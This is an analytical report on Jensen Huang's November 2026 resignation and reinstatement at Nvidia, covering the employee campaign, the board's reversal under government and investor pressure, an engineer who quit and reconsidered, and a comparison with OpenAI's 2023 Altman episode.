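Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital Management and Gavin Baker of Atreides Management, whose firms held Nvidia shares, wrote to the board separately on 13 November. They asked the directors not to rush to replace Huang and to keep "all options on the table", including his return. Their request was more cautious than the public letter's because it didn't require the directors to reverse themselves before they knew what the investigators had found.

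### Whether Huang was denied due process

"Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice," the organisers wrote. Due process in American constitutional law restrains the government, so a private company's board does not owe it to a chief executive. The organisers were appealing to a more general idea of fairness, that a person should hear an accusation and be able to answer it before anyone decides. They accepted that 33 years in charge did not put Huang above accountability, but argued that accountability "requires evidence, a fair hearing, and a reasoned decision."

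A parody website, *Fuck This Bullshit*, replied with its own open letter asking the campaigners to stop. Its unnamed writers described it as satire unconnected to Nvidia, Huang or the Stand with Jensen campaign. Judging by its contents, it was written between 13 and 17 November. One version still had blanks for the writers' identity and contact address and gave no signature count, so it doesn't show how many people agreed with it. Its arguments are still serious enough to consider.

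The parody pointed out that the campaigners called Huang "removed" when the company's filing said he had resigned. But if Bloomberg's account is right, the board left him no choice, and "removed" is more accurate. The parody made a better point by citing his email to employees, in which he offered no excuse for his infidelity. He also resigned without setting conditions. If someone gives up the chance to contest a decision, it isn't obvious that strangers should insist on a hearing for him. The reports that he was discussing a comeback weaken this argument, since they suggest he had not really accepted the outcome.

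The main disagreement was about timing. The parody argued that due process means "an investigation followed by a decision", and that reinstating Huang first would reverse that order. The campaigners could answer that the board had already reversed it by letting him go a day after announcing who would lead the inquiry. Reinstatement would only have restored the position of 8 November, when the directors evidently didn't think he had to leave while the lawyers investigated.

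The critics' best answer is that the report of a relationship with a direct subordinate had changed the circumstances by the 11th. Investigators might need to question her, her colleagues and others whose pay and careers he controlled. Witnesses are less likely to speak freely about a chief executive who is still in office or has just returned in triumph. This objection applies even if Huang had done nothing wrong, because it concerns the reliability of the inquiry the campaigners said they wanted.

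The campaigners did not address that report in the passages the press quoted. They focused on the suspected spy and wrote that they had seen no evidence for the allegation and that "suspicion or association alone" was not enough to end Huang's leadership. They had a strong case on that allegation, which remained unproven. The parody's writers replied that nobody had seen the evidence because the investigation was unfinished, which explains the lack of evidence but doesn't justify acting without it. But if the board acted because of the relationship with a subordinate, the campaigners were arguing against a reason the board didn't have.

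The directors gave no reason, so the campaigners could hardly have known it. The lack of an explanation is the strongest part of their case, whether or not Huang deserved to return. But they admitted that they had no access to the board's private deliberations, so they could say only that nobody had shown them he received a fair hearing, not that he had been denied one.

The parody replied to the charge of "mob justice" that directors who question a chief executive are doing their job, and that the "six-figure crowd with the hashtag" looked more like a mob. The campaigners were indeed using a signature counter to press for one result while asking for a decision based on evidence. A large number of signatures might be some evidence of morale or investor confidence, but not of what Huang did.

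The board could have avoided much of this argument by putting Huang on leave and Kress in charge until the lawyers reported. Leave would have kept him away from witnesses without ending his career at Nvidia before the inquiry had found anything.

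## The interim period, the reinstatement and the staff's welcome, 13 to 23 November

Colette Kress became interim chief executive with a reputation for standing up to Huang. Reuters' *Colette Kress, The CFO Who Challenged Huang's Bets, is Nvidia's Interim CEO* (2026) cites two people who described her as an important counterweight to him because his success gave him great freedom on big decisions, though the role caused some conflict. Her reputation may have appealed to the directors who had just pushed Huang out, but it was less likely to win over the many employees who wanted him back.

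### The results call of 17 November

On 17 November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue above $100 billion for the first time. The results beat Wall Street's forecasts, and Kress called it a great quarter. They don't measure how well the company worked under her, because the quarter had ended before Huang left.

Harvey Jones, the new chair, told investors on the call that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did "not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". The same day, Huang announced in a letter that he was ready to return if the board wanted him. Several people told CNBC that the letter had greatly energised employees, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site that summarised CNBC's reporting. Until then, staff who asked for his return had only press reports to suggest that he wanted the job.

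Despite good results, the shares fell again the next day and stood 37% below their 52-week high. 凤凰网's *英伟达全员大会细节曝光* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* report, puts Nvidia's market value at $3.66 trillion, down from nearly $6 trillion a month earlier. Some of that loss came before Huang resigned.

### The staff meeting of 18 November

Kress met the whole company for about an hour on the morning of 18 November, at the Santa Clara headquarters and over Microsoft Teams. A former employee told CNBC that Nvidia usually holds such a meeting the morning after quarterly results, so the six-day wait that a communications executive criticised in Lake's article seems to have followed the normal timetable. The wait therefore looks less like evasion, but Kress did not call an earlier meeting in a week when staff badly wanted one.

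She opened by urging everyone to move forward. According to *The New York Times*, which reviewed the video, she said that Nvidia's ambition, passion for innovation and commitments to customers, partners and shareholders would not change. Several long-serving executives joined her on stage, including Ian Buck, the most popular alternative to Huang in Blind's analysis of employees' posts. They answered questions employees had sent in beforehand, as Huang used to do.

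Jones repeated that Huang would not be coming back as chief executive. He acknowledged Huang's enormous contribution and said their long friendship had made the board's decisions especially hard. He said it wasn't realistic to look for another Huang, but there were good managers with the right engineering background, strategic judgement and cultural fit. The board had hired an outside search firm to find one.

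Chris Malachowsky, who co-founded Nvidia with Huang and had known him for more than three decades, choked up as he spoke. He recalled that the founders had agreed at the start on a few core values, including the highest standards, honesty and candid communication, and he said that the recent breach of core standards troubled him deeply. He did not say which standards he meant, but he came closer to telling employees what had gone wrong than Jones or Kress had in their first messages.

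Kress also offered to move Nvidia's annual performance review, after which employees usually receive raises and new shares, from March to December. *Nvidia Moves Pay Reviews to December After Jensen Huang’s Exit* (EconoTimes, 2026) presents this as an attempt to keep engineers, while *Nvidia promises employee pay raises, equity before December to quell unrest* (Freedman, 2026) puts more weight on morale. Nvidia could easily have had both aims. If it sets share awards in dollars, as many American technology companies do, an award made when the price was 37% below its peak would contain about 59% more shares than one made at the peak (1 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 1.59). Employees who stayed would gain a good deal if the price recovered.

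### How much strain there was

The early review suggests that executives took the risk of departures seriously, but it doesn't show that many people were leaving. Nader Khalil had warned the board that irreplaceable colleagues were considering leaving, and one robotics engineer had resigned publicly. Reports of the staff meeting describe anxiety and disagreement but give no examples of delayed products or teams that had stopped work.

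The Hindustan Times described Kress's leadership as "under strain" in a headline on 20 November. People who attended the staff meeting two days earlier told CNBC that the general mood favoured Huang's return. Some executives disagreed with Jones's position, and one employee asked why he had been so categorical when the investigation wasn't finished.

These complaints were about Jones and the board's refusal, and Kress could not overrule either. Another attendee told CNBC that employees had received the executives' explanations well and were glad to see them taking a visible role. Kress was in a difficult position because she was asking people to move on while Huang was publicly offering to return. She also had no part in the talks to bring him back, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *How Trump, Vance and a ‘war room’ brought Jensen Huang back*.

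Some employees were looking forward to an Nvidia without Huang. Three current and former employees told *The New York Times* that his political relationship with President Donald Trump and his position on AI safety evaluations had alienated some staff over the previous year. An apology for the affair would not have addressed these objections. The newspaper also quoted Nik Spirin, an AI engineer at Nvidia, who had called Huang the soul and the brain of the company.

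### The announcement of 23 November

On Monday 23 November, Nvidia announced that the board had reinstated Huang as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Six days earlier, Jones had told investors that Huang would not be reinstated. The directors did not acknowledge in the announcement that they had changed their minds.

The directors had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, as they had when they accepted his resignation. He was no longer on the board, so presumably the same ten people made opposite decisions within 12 days. Boards like to appear united, so a unanimous vote is poor evidence of how much the directors argued beforehand.

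The directors wrote that, after discussions and meetings with Huang, they were satisfied with his "candor and ability to lead NVIDIA". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang talks succession, Trump, and therapy in his first all-hands meeting* (2026) reports that they had raised concerns about both his conduct and his candor before he resigned. In the announcement, they did not mention his conduct or any penalty, or disclose what he had told them.

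The directors said they had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and were confident on that basis that Huang's return posed no national security risk. They did not name the officials or describe the input. Intelligence agencies can judge better than a law firm whether a foreign spy obtained anything from Huang, so it made sense to ask the government. But the board's own committee had not finished investigating, and the directors were relying on the word of an administration whose president wanted Huang back.

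The committee's investigation would "proceed to conclusion", with Huang's support and cooperation. The announcement says the investigation concerns reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. If that is the full scope, nobody was formally investigating his reported relationship with a vice-president who answered to him, which was probably why the board had acted on 11 November.

Two of the measures could restrain Huang after the investigation ends. The board had recently formed a National Security and Export Control Committee, made up only of independent directors, to oversee trade compliance and national security risks. The committee would have its own lawyers, who would bring in specialist advisers. Nvidia would also look for a chief compliance officer, a new post reporting to the board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. That reporting line matters because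 a compliance officer who depends on the chief executive for pay and promotion is badly placed to investigate him. Jones would stay on as chair, a role separate from Huang's.

The organisers of the Stand with Jensen letter got their main request, Huang's reinstatement while the investigation continued, but not the explanation or the published evidence they had also asked for. One employee had asked why Jones was so definite before the investigators finished, and the opposite decision also came before they had finished.

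### Huang's return to the office

Huang went to the Santa Clara headquarters the same day. Employees lined the stairs and the railings of three floors around the lobby, clapping and chanting his name, according to iNews24's *'컴백' 젠슨 황 껴안고 엉엉 운 여직원* (2026). Some shouted that they loved him, and someone shouted that it was time to get to work. AFP's *Nvidia staff chant, holler and hug at Huang's triumphant return* (2026) calls the welcome "rapturous".

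He bowed his head to the employees. He wore a plain navy work jacket and trainers instead of his usual black leather jacket. He told them he was "terribly sorry" for putting them "through all of this" and had made "some very terrible mistakes". *Woman hugs Jensen Huang in emotional return to Nvidia* (Stevenson, 2026) describes the video as showing an employee cross the room during the apology and give him a long hug while others cheered. He thanked the staff for another chance and said, "I'm going to be a better CEO the second time around." He also joked that it was his first day at work and he needed a new computer from the IT department.

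Much of the coverage relied on videos that spread on social media. *Jensen Huang Is Back!* (Kharade, 2026) reports that Ming-Yu Liu, a research executive at Nvidia, shared one of them. The affection in the videos looks real, but people who were unhappy about Huang's return had little reason to go down to the lobby, and less reason to film it. *Jensen Huang returns to applause from employees at Nvidia HQ* (Freedman, 2026) put the applause and the anonymous complaint about "the worst outcome" in the same headline, which is probably a fairer picture of the staff than the videos alone.

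### The staff meeting of 24 November and after

The next day Huang held an hour-long meeting for all employees, and Marisa Kabas published a transcript of his remarks. People who spoke to reporters said he called it the hardest meeting he had ever led. *Jensen Huang Apologizes to Nvidia Staff in First All-Hands Since His Return* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as telling staff, "I hurt all of you." He said he was in daily therapy for the behaviour that had led to his departure.

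He also acknowledged that he had violated parts of Nvidia's code of conduct. In his email of 8 November, he had admitted being unfaithful to his wife but not breaking any company rule. The new admission strengthened the case of the employees who had objected that he was getting an exception. They could now cite his own admission, rather than press reports, to argue that he had broken rules that also applied to them, and the board had announced no consequence beyond the 11 days he had already spent away.

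Huang told employees that Nvidia did not need a succession plan. Many of them had wanted him back because they thought nobody could replace him, and the previous two weeks of turmoil had given them some reason to think so. But the difficulty of replacing him is also the best argument for a plan, because without one Nvidia would face much the same problem if he fell ill.

Huang denied that the government had done him a favour. *Jensen Huang denies special government treatment at first Nvidia all-hands since return* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him describing internet rumours that "apparently I'm a tech bro, and therefore I'm back" and calling them "completely untrue". He may have meant only that officials had told the board what they knew about him and had not bent any rules. Still, the vice-president of the United States worked to get him reinstated, which happens for very few chief executives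 who lose their jobs.

By 25 November the company was trying to persuade the market that it was operating as usual, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Jensen Huang’s Vision for the New Nvidia* (2026). ANI's *Missed Nvidia for Like 2 Weeks* (2026) reports that Huang joked publicly in early December about having missed Nvidia for about two weeks.

### Why the board changed its mind

In the announcement, Jones said that reinstating Huang was in the best interests of "our stockholders, employees, partners and customers". Huang thanked employees, shareholders, industry leaders and partners for "their extraordinary support". Neither man said appeals from employees had influenced the decision. The best evidence on whether they did is the order of events and what politicians and Huang's allies have told reporters.

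The order of events suggests that employees were not the decisive influence. Thousands of people who called themselves employees had signed the public letter by 17 November, but Jones ruled out Huang's return that day and again on the 18th, in front of the staff. More employees apparently signed over the next few days, but the directors already knew that thousands of people at Nvidia wanted him back.

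The larger change after the 18th was in Washington. Stanciuc summarises a *New York Times* report that Trump returned from a trip to China at the end of that week and asked Vice-President JD Vance to talk to Huang. Vance spoke to Huang privately over the weekend, and according to the *Financial Times* one of Huang's allies arranged a 45-minute call between them. Vance then worked to get the board an assurance that the administration did not consider Huang a national security threat, and a statement that he wasn't facing criminal charges. Trump told the newspaper that he first checked with the attorney general, Todd Blanche, and the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, because he did not want to recommend Huang and then "have somebody get indicted".

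Trump likes to take credit for things, and Huang's and Vance's representatives declined to comment, but the directors confirmed the central point when they cited senior government input. The first assurance Vance reportedly sought also matches what they wrote about national security. The announcement does not mention criminal charges. Trump said on the Monday that it was "a lot easier to convince them yesterday" than a week and a half before, which suggests that the board decided on Sunday 22 November and that someone had tried and failed to persuade it around the time of the resignation.

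The directors felt able to bring Huang back once they were assured that he was not a security risk, but that doesn't fully explain why they wanted to, since they could have carried on looking for a successor. Learning that the president wanted Huang back was probably a reason in itself, because Nvidia needs export licences.

Trump attributed the board's reversal to the fall in the share price, which is plausible because directors answer to shareholders. The funds of Gavin Baker and Brad Gerstner, the investors who had written to the board, together hold billions of dollars of Nvidia stock. The *Financial Times* reported that Huang's allies, including Travis Kalanick of Uber and John Underwood, an executive at Goldman Sachs, began lobbying within hours of the resignation. AFP's *'A handshake with Jensen'* (2026), republished as *Why Big Tech fought to save Jensen Huang* (Kitson, 2026), describes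 several leaders of the campaign as close to Trump, so the pressure from investors partly overlapped with the pressure from the government.

The influence of customers and suppliers on the directors is harder to assess. Under Huang, Nvidia bought stakes in start-ups and cloud companies that use its chips, and guaranteed some of their data centre deals. AFP credits him with holding this network together, and Elon Musk had warned that many agreements depended on Huang's word. If a large supplier had told the directors that it would not honour such an agreement without Huang, they would have had a very strong reason to reinstate him. AFP gives no example of a supplier doing so, but the risk may have mattered more to the directors than any actual loss.

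Employees probably influenced the board mostly by making it harder to keep saying no. Khalil had sent his warning to senior managers as well as the directors, and some executives disagreed with Jones openly enough for CNBC to hear of it. A board can ignore a signature counter fairly easily, but it depends on senior managers to run the company and keep its best engineers. The decision to bring the pay review forward shows that Kress was worried about keeping staff by the 18th. Jones was still refusing then, though the worry may have made him readier to accept a way out when Vance provided one.

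Staff support probably made the reversal easier without causing it. If thousands of employees had signed a letter against Huang's return, the directors would have found it much harder to describe reinstatement as good for employees, whatever Trump wanted. But given the same share price and the same assurances from Washington, the directors would most likely have brought Huang back even if the staff had been quieter. They would most likely not have done so that weekend without the assurances.

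There was also pressure in the other direction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called on 15 November for a shake-up and an outside chief executive, so the administration was divided. According to a Free Press Journal headline linked from Kanchwala's article, Trump had suggested that Tim Cook of Apple could lead Nvidia, then backed Huang. Bill George (2026), in *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros*, argued in *Fortune* that the board had finally recognised a national security problem it had neglected. The new committee and compliance officer look like a response to people such as Bessent and George, who were worried about where Nvidia's chips were going as well as about Huang. Employees had not asked for either measure in their published appeals.

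## The robotics engineer who quit and then reconsidered

Darrell Dai (Shiqin Dai), a senior research engineer in robotics in Shanghai, is the only Nvidia employee named in press reports up to 26 November as having resigned over Huang's exit. He announced on X on 15 November that he was leaving, and had completed the formalities by the 21st. On the 23rd, after the board reinstated Huang, he wrote that he might have acted too fast.

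Dai had been at Nvidia for about a year, since November 2025, according to *Who Is Darrell Dai?* (Shrivastav, 2026). Before that, he had been a founding engineer at the robotics company EngineAI and had worked at another robotics company, LimX Dynamics. He worked for Nvidia in China, where staff chat groups had been quiet after the resignation, so such an open statement under his own name was unusual.

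Some outlets, including the Taiwanese site Newtalk in 林 (2026), *黃仁勳下台他怒丟離職單！*, date the post to 14 November. Shanghai is 16 hours ahead of California, so both dates may be right.

### What Dai admired about Huang

Dai began with Huang's record of backing technologies early. Tom's Hardware quotes him as admiring Huang's "willingness to invest in a future that was not yet obvious." One of his examples was the programming platform CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, about five years before neural networks trained on its chips began to win image-recognition contests. IT Home's *英伟达机器人学习工程师戴士钦宣布辞职* (2026) reports that Dai credited Huang's early decisions on CUDA and AI with helping build the infrastructure that the whole AI industry now runs on.

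Dai saw the same foresight in robotics. Under Huang, Nvidia had invested in the field, shared open-source tools and projects, and built computing platforms to bring AI into the physical world. Dai had a more personal stake in this argument than in the one about CUDA. Robotics is still a long-term bet for Nvidia, which earns most of its money from data centres, and a new chief executive who wanted quicker returns might have cut it. However, Colette Kress told staff three days later that Nvidia's ambitions would not change.

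The culture mattered most to him. He wrote that Nvidia encouraged engineers to explore, take risks and learn from their mistakes. Five days after his post, the *New York Times* reported that Huang humiliated employees in front of their colleagues. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because people who expect public humiliation tend to avoid risks. TechSpot's *Nvidia engineer who quit over Jensen Huang's departure* (2026) drily assumed that Dai had never been the target of an outburst.

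Huang had defended his manner months before the scandal. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that he immediately criticised everybody's work to improve it, not to punish anyone. An engineer in Shanghai, far from headquarters, may well have been encouraged by Huang without ever being shouted at.

### The "Top 5" emails

Dai's main example of the culture was the "Top 5" emails, which Nvidia staff also call "Top-5 Things" or T5Ts. According to former employees' accounts in Entrepreneur, Nvidia expected people to email Huang and their own managers every week with the five priorities they were working on. Creator Economy's *15 Life and Work Principles from Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)* quotes Huang describing the contents more loosely, as "what you observed, did, or learned."

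The emails had to be short. One former executive recalled double-spaced messages with one sentence per line and probably no more than five or six lines. If Huang or anyone else wanted to know more, they were supposed to talk to the sender instead of asking for another email.

Employees sent Top 5 emails to their teams and to executives, and Huang could read them too, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. He used them instead of formal status reports, which he thought were too watered down. In most large companies, several managers summarise a junior engineer's finding before it reaches the chief executive, and any of them can soften it or leave it out. A Top 5 email reached Huang in the engineer's own words, and he could reply directly. Dai wrote that this connection mattered in such a big company because it made every engineer feel that their ideas could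 still be heard.

It is less clear how often Huang heard them. Cohen and Huang himself both said he read about 100 emails each morning, or 700 a week. *The Secrets Of The Man Who Made Nvidia* (Cohen, 2024) says he read all the emails, but that would have been impossible if all 42,000 employees wrote weekly, because he would have needed 60 weeks to read one from each. After a year, Dai could have expected Huang to have read about one of his.

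That estimate is probably too low, because Huang read more emails on Sunday nights and many employees presumably didn't write every week. The Creator Economy newsletter questioned how many lower-level staff sent him updates at all. But employees can feel heard even if the chief executive doesn't read their emails often. It may be enough that a message might reach him, and that they know a colleague who got an answer.

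The arrangement also depended on Huang's habits. If his successor preferred formal reports, an engineer in Shanghai would lose direct contact with the CEO. In November, Dai wanted information from the board, and employees' emails to Huang did not oblige the board to provide any.

### His complaint, and how the press described it

Dai said he did not know all the facts about the allegations against Huang and would not judge them before the investigation ended, according to *黄仁勋卸任引发员工离职* (宋, 2026). He added that admiring Huang did not mean Huang should escape scrutiny.

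He complained that employees had to accept Huang's departure, and whatever it might do to Nvidia's strategy and culture, without an adequate explanation. He did not know what would happen to the company's direction or to the people who did the actual work. He argued that a great company depends on its leadership, its governance and the people who carry out its plans, and that it needs employees' trust and sense of belonging.

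Accounts of the post don't mention a demand that the board reinstate Huang, whereas the people who signed the public letter asked for both disclosure and reinstatement. Dai was right that the company had given no reason. He wouldn't have learned much by waiting for the staff meeting on 18 November before deciding to leave, because the speakers only hinted at what had gone wrong.

Journalists summarised his motives differently. The first Tom's Hardware headline gave "lack of transparency around Jensen Huang's exit" as his reason. GRYOnline.pl's *„Postanowiłem odejść z NVIDII”* likewise described an engineer who didn't want to work for a company that had not explained why Huang left. Hindustan Times' *China-based Nvidia engineer quits after Jensen Huang’s exit* (2026) was more cautious and wrote that he "claims to have resigned".

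By 24 November the usual version of the story was shorter. The headlines of Hindustan Times' *Nvidia employee who quit over Jensen Huang’s exit* (2026) and Roach's *Nvidia engineer who quit over Jensen Huang's exit* (2026) did not mention the missing explanation. TechSpot wrote that the engineer had quit "in protest", and Miraflor wrote in *Did an Nvidia engineer leave his job after Jensen Huang resigned?* (2026) that he left "in solidarity with Huang".

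"Quit over Huang's exit" is correct but incomplete. Dai wrote that Huang's vision and the engineering culture Huang had shaped were important reasons he had wanted to stay, and that Huang's departure made him decide to leave. "In solidarity" is more misleading, because it suggests that Dai sided with Huang on allegations Dai said he couldn't yet judge.

The headlines about transparency also leave out that much of Dai's post praised Huang. Even a full explanation from the board would not have given Dai back the leader he admired. He seems to have quit over both the loss of Huang and the lack of a full explanation, and the post alone doesn't establish which mattered more.

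### His departure and second thoughts

On 21 November Dai posted a farewell. Sing Tao Daily's *黃仁勳回歸Nvidia* (2026) reports that he had returned his equipment, handed in his door pass and signed the exit papers, and that it felt a little unreal to him because it happened so fast. Nvidia closed his internal account around midday on his last day, earlier than he had expected, so he couldn't send his handover documents.

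By then Harvey Jones, the board's chair, had ruled out Huang's return twice, to investors on the 17th and to staff on the 18th, so Dai had good reason to think the change was permanent when he completed his exit. The board reversed itself two days later.

Dai responded on X on 23 November. "Welcome back, Jensen," he wrote, adding that he was happy for his friends and former colleagues. He said he "may have moved too quickly" and was "open to exploring the possibility of returning", but did not want to rush into another big decision. According to IT Home's *“我可能行动太快了”* (2026), he posted a similar statement on LinkedIn and said he wanted to rest and reflect so that he could choose with a clearer head.

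Some outlets made Dai's change of mind sound more definite than it was. Sing Tao reported in its headline that he regretted resigning and hoped to return. Dai had written publicly only that he might have been hasty and would consider returning, and no one had yet made him an offer.

Huang's return addressed some of the worries in Dai's first post. The man who had backed robotics and read the emails was in charge again, so an abrupt change of strategy or culture was less likely. But the complaint about transparency remained, because the directors still didn't tell employees why Huang had left, and his reinstatement was nearly as hard to understand as his resignation.

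Employees learned a little more the next day, when Huang admitted to them that he had violated parts of the code of conduct. Dai had already welcomed him back by then, so the admission can't explain why Dai was ready to consider returning. The new committee on national security and export controls and the planned chief compliance officer may improve oversight of the company, but neither requires the board to explain its decisions to staff.

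Dai didn't mention transparency again in the published parts of his later statement. This is weak evidence that losing Huang had mattered more to him than the lack of an explanation, because people seldom repeat grievances in a short message welcoming back a former boss, especially if they might want their own jobs back. He may also have meant to ask his questions before accepting any offer.

### Whether Nvidia took him back

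On 24 November the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in *黄仁勋重返英伟达，为他离职的工程师能回去吗？* (2026) that it had found no public sign that Nvidia had invited Dai back. The company had announced no plan to rehire people who had left because of Huang's resignation, and someone inside Nvidia told the reporter they had not heard of one.

Miraflor wrote on the 25th that Dai had not said whether the company had offered him his old role. On the 26th, Tâm Dương (2026) was still asking in the headline of *Kỹ sư cao cấp nghỉ việc ủng hộ ông Jensen Huang* whether Nvidia would rehire him. Nvidia may have replied privately or later, so it is uncertain whether he had his job back by early December.

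TechSpot reported that most commenters thought it would be a bit hypocritical of Nvidia to refuse a man who had left in support of Huang. Huang himself had also resigned in November and got his job back within two weeks. But managers could have ordinary reasons to hesitate, such as having already reassigned the engineer's work, and three days of silence after his post is not evidence of a refusal.

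### Other resignations

Newtalk reports that some employees left in protest, but its only example is Dai. Yicai noted that Nvidia had not disclosed how many people had resigned because of Huang's exit, so it is unclear whether anyone else did.

Someone who had just received a job offer from Nvidia told Yicai that confidence inside the company had fallen, that interns were less sure of getting permanent posts, and that some staff were said to be sending out CVs. This person turned the offer down two hours before Huang's return was announced, but said they had mainly been comparing the two jobs and that Huang's presence was not the main factor.

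Investors also took the risk of departures seriously. On the 17 November results call, a Bank of America analyst asked Kress how Nvidia would keep its employees, and she replied that stabilising the workforce was perhaps management's most important job at that moment.

Nvidia also loses employees in normal times. Fortune reported a turnover rate of 2.5% for fiscal year 2025, which is very low, but at that rate a company of 42,000 people would still lose about 1,050 a year, or roughly 32 in the 11 days of Huang's absence. Dai's resignation would have gone unnoticed among these if he hadn't written about it. Even if the crisis had doubled the usual rate, outsiders would probably not have noticed another 32 people leaving quietly.

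Eleven days was also too short for many people to act on a decision to leave. Someone who started looking for work on 12 November would rarely have signed a contract by the 23rd, and Kress's promise of early raises and share awards in December gave employees a reason to wait. So the lack of an exodus by 23 November doesn't prove that Nader Khalil was wrong to warn the board about departures. If the board had held out another six months, more people might have left.

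Some analysts told Yicai that Nvidia's low turnover was largely due to employees' loyalty to Huang and his engineering culture, and that the company could lose key people if its leadership changed. They may be right, although years of rising share prices also gave staff a strong financial reason to stay. Dai's account of why he had wanted to work there is one example that supports the analysts' explanation.

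Dai was not a typical employee. He had been at Nvidia for one year, while about two in five of its staff had been there for at least five years and one in five for a decade or more. He had also worked for two other robotics companies since the start of 2024, so he was used to changing jobs. Journalists noticed him because he resigned publicly and explained himself well. Employees who felt the same but stayed, or who left without posting about it, would not have made the news.

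Dai's case shows that at least one employee cared enough about Huang's departure, and how the board handled it, to give up his job. It also explains one person's reasons in more detail than any signature count or poll. But it can't be used to estimate how many of the other 42,000 employees were close to leaving. Nvidia's next annual turnover figure won't help much either, since 32 extra resignations would raise it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

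## Comparison with the OpenAI staff revolt of 2023

Within a day of Huang's resignation, journalists were comparing his supporters with OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back less than five days later, after almost every employee had threatened to leave. Nvidia's employees also got their chief executive back, but they had much less power over their board.

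### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to put its mission, AI that benefits all of humanity, ahead of investors' profits. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sat on the board with four others, who could outvote them: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur.

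On Friday 17 November, Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever told him on a video call that he was fired. Altman asked whether he could help with anything, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which retells the events from Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, and several senior researchers followed.

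By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. They agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but missed the deadline to do so. On Sunday he and Brockman went to the office to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, as mediator. Murati intended to rehire them both, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. Dozens of employees announced that they were quitting.

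In the OpenAI staff letter of Monday 20 November, 745 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had told Altman three days earlier that he was fired, also signed and publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal. The same day, Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team and was ready to hire OpenAI's other employees at matching salaries.

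OpenAI employees also had money at risk. The company's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff depended on occasional sales to outside investors to cash out. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt. Some investors considered writing down their stakes in OpenAI to zero. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

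The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair of a new board that also included the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back.

The departing directors had insisted on an outside inquiry into Altman's conduct, but Altman had a say in who would oversee it. He had texted Nadella a proposed board of the same three men who were later appointed, with Taylor handling the investigation. In March 2024 the lawyers who conducted the inquiry concluded that his behavior "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI did not publish a written report.

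### What the board knew, and why employees signed

Much of what outsiders now know about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. Lawyers questioned former directors and executives under oath in 2025 and 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI. The jury did not rule on whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

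OpenAI's board had far more evidence than it shared with staff. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, dated 1 October 2025, Sutskever confirms that he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. He had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The memo accused Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Ortutay and O'Brien's (2026) report from the trial, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

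Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. Murati complained that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman rejected the portrayal and testified that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

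These witnesses had interests of their own. Toner had lost her seat in the dispute, and Sutskever had started a rival company. But Sutskever also had a reason not to damage OpenAI, since he valued his remaining stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The accounts agree well enough to make it likely that the directors acted on a long-running loss of trust, whether or not they judged Altman fairly.

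Employees might not have sided with the board even if they had seen this evidence. Murati and Sutskever had supplied some of it and still signed the letter. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers also called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on AI safety. She too had signed, and she told the jury she did so because she feared that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She had thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from falling apart.

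Toner gave a less flattering explanation in May 2024, saying that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. She was not a neutral observer, but the fear would have been reasonable once he looked likely to win.

These three cases don't establish how many of the 745 signers had doubts about Altman. Sutskever, Murati and Campbell were unusual, and Campbell was a witness for the side suing him. Most signers may simply have wanted him back. But the three show that an employee could sign a letter demanding a chief executive's return without trusting him, so a signature for Huang at Nvidia doesn't prove that the signer trusted Huang.

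### Who compared the two episodes in November 2026

Many of the comparisons were made in passing. On 12 November, Fried, Mills and Curi (2026) wrote in *Jensen out*, an Axios newsletter, that the news "dwarfs" the chaos at OpenAI in 2023, but they were comparing the effects on the AI industry, not the behaviour of employees. Garfinkle (2026), in *Jensen Huang’s return is what Silicon Valley wanted*, remarked that Altman had been through "a very similar ordeal" and quoted Altman's one-word welcome on X, "Jensen!" Shrivastav (2026), in *From Steve Jobs To Sam Altman*, included Altman in a list of returning tech founders.

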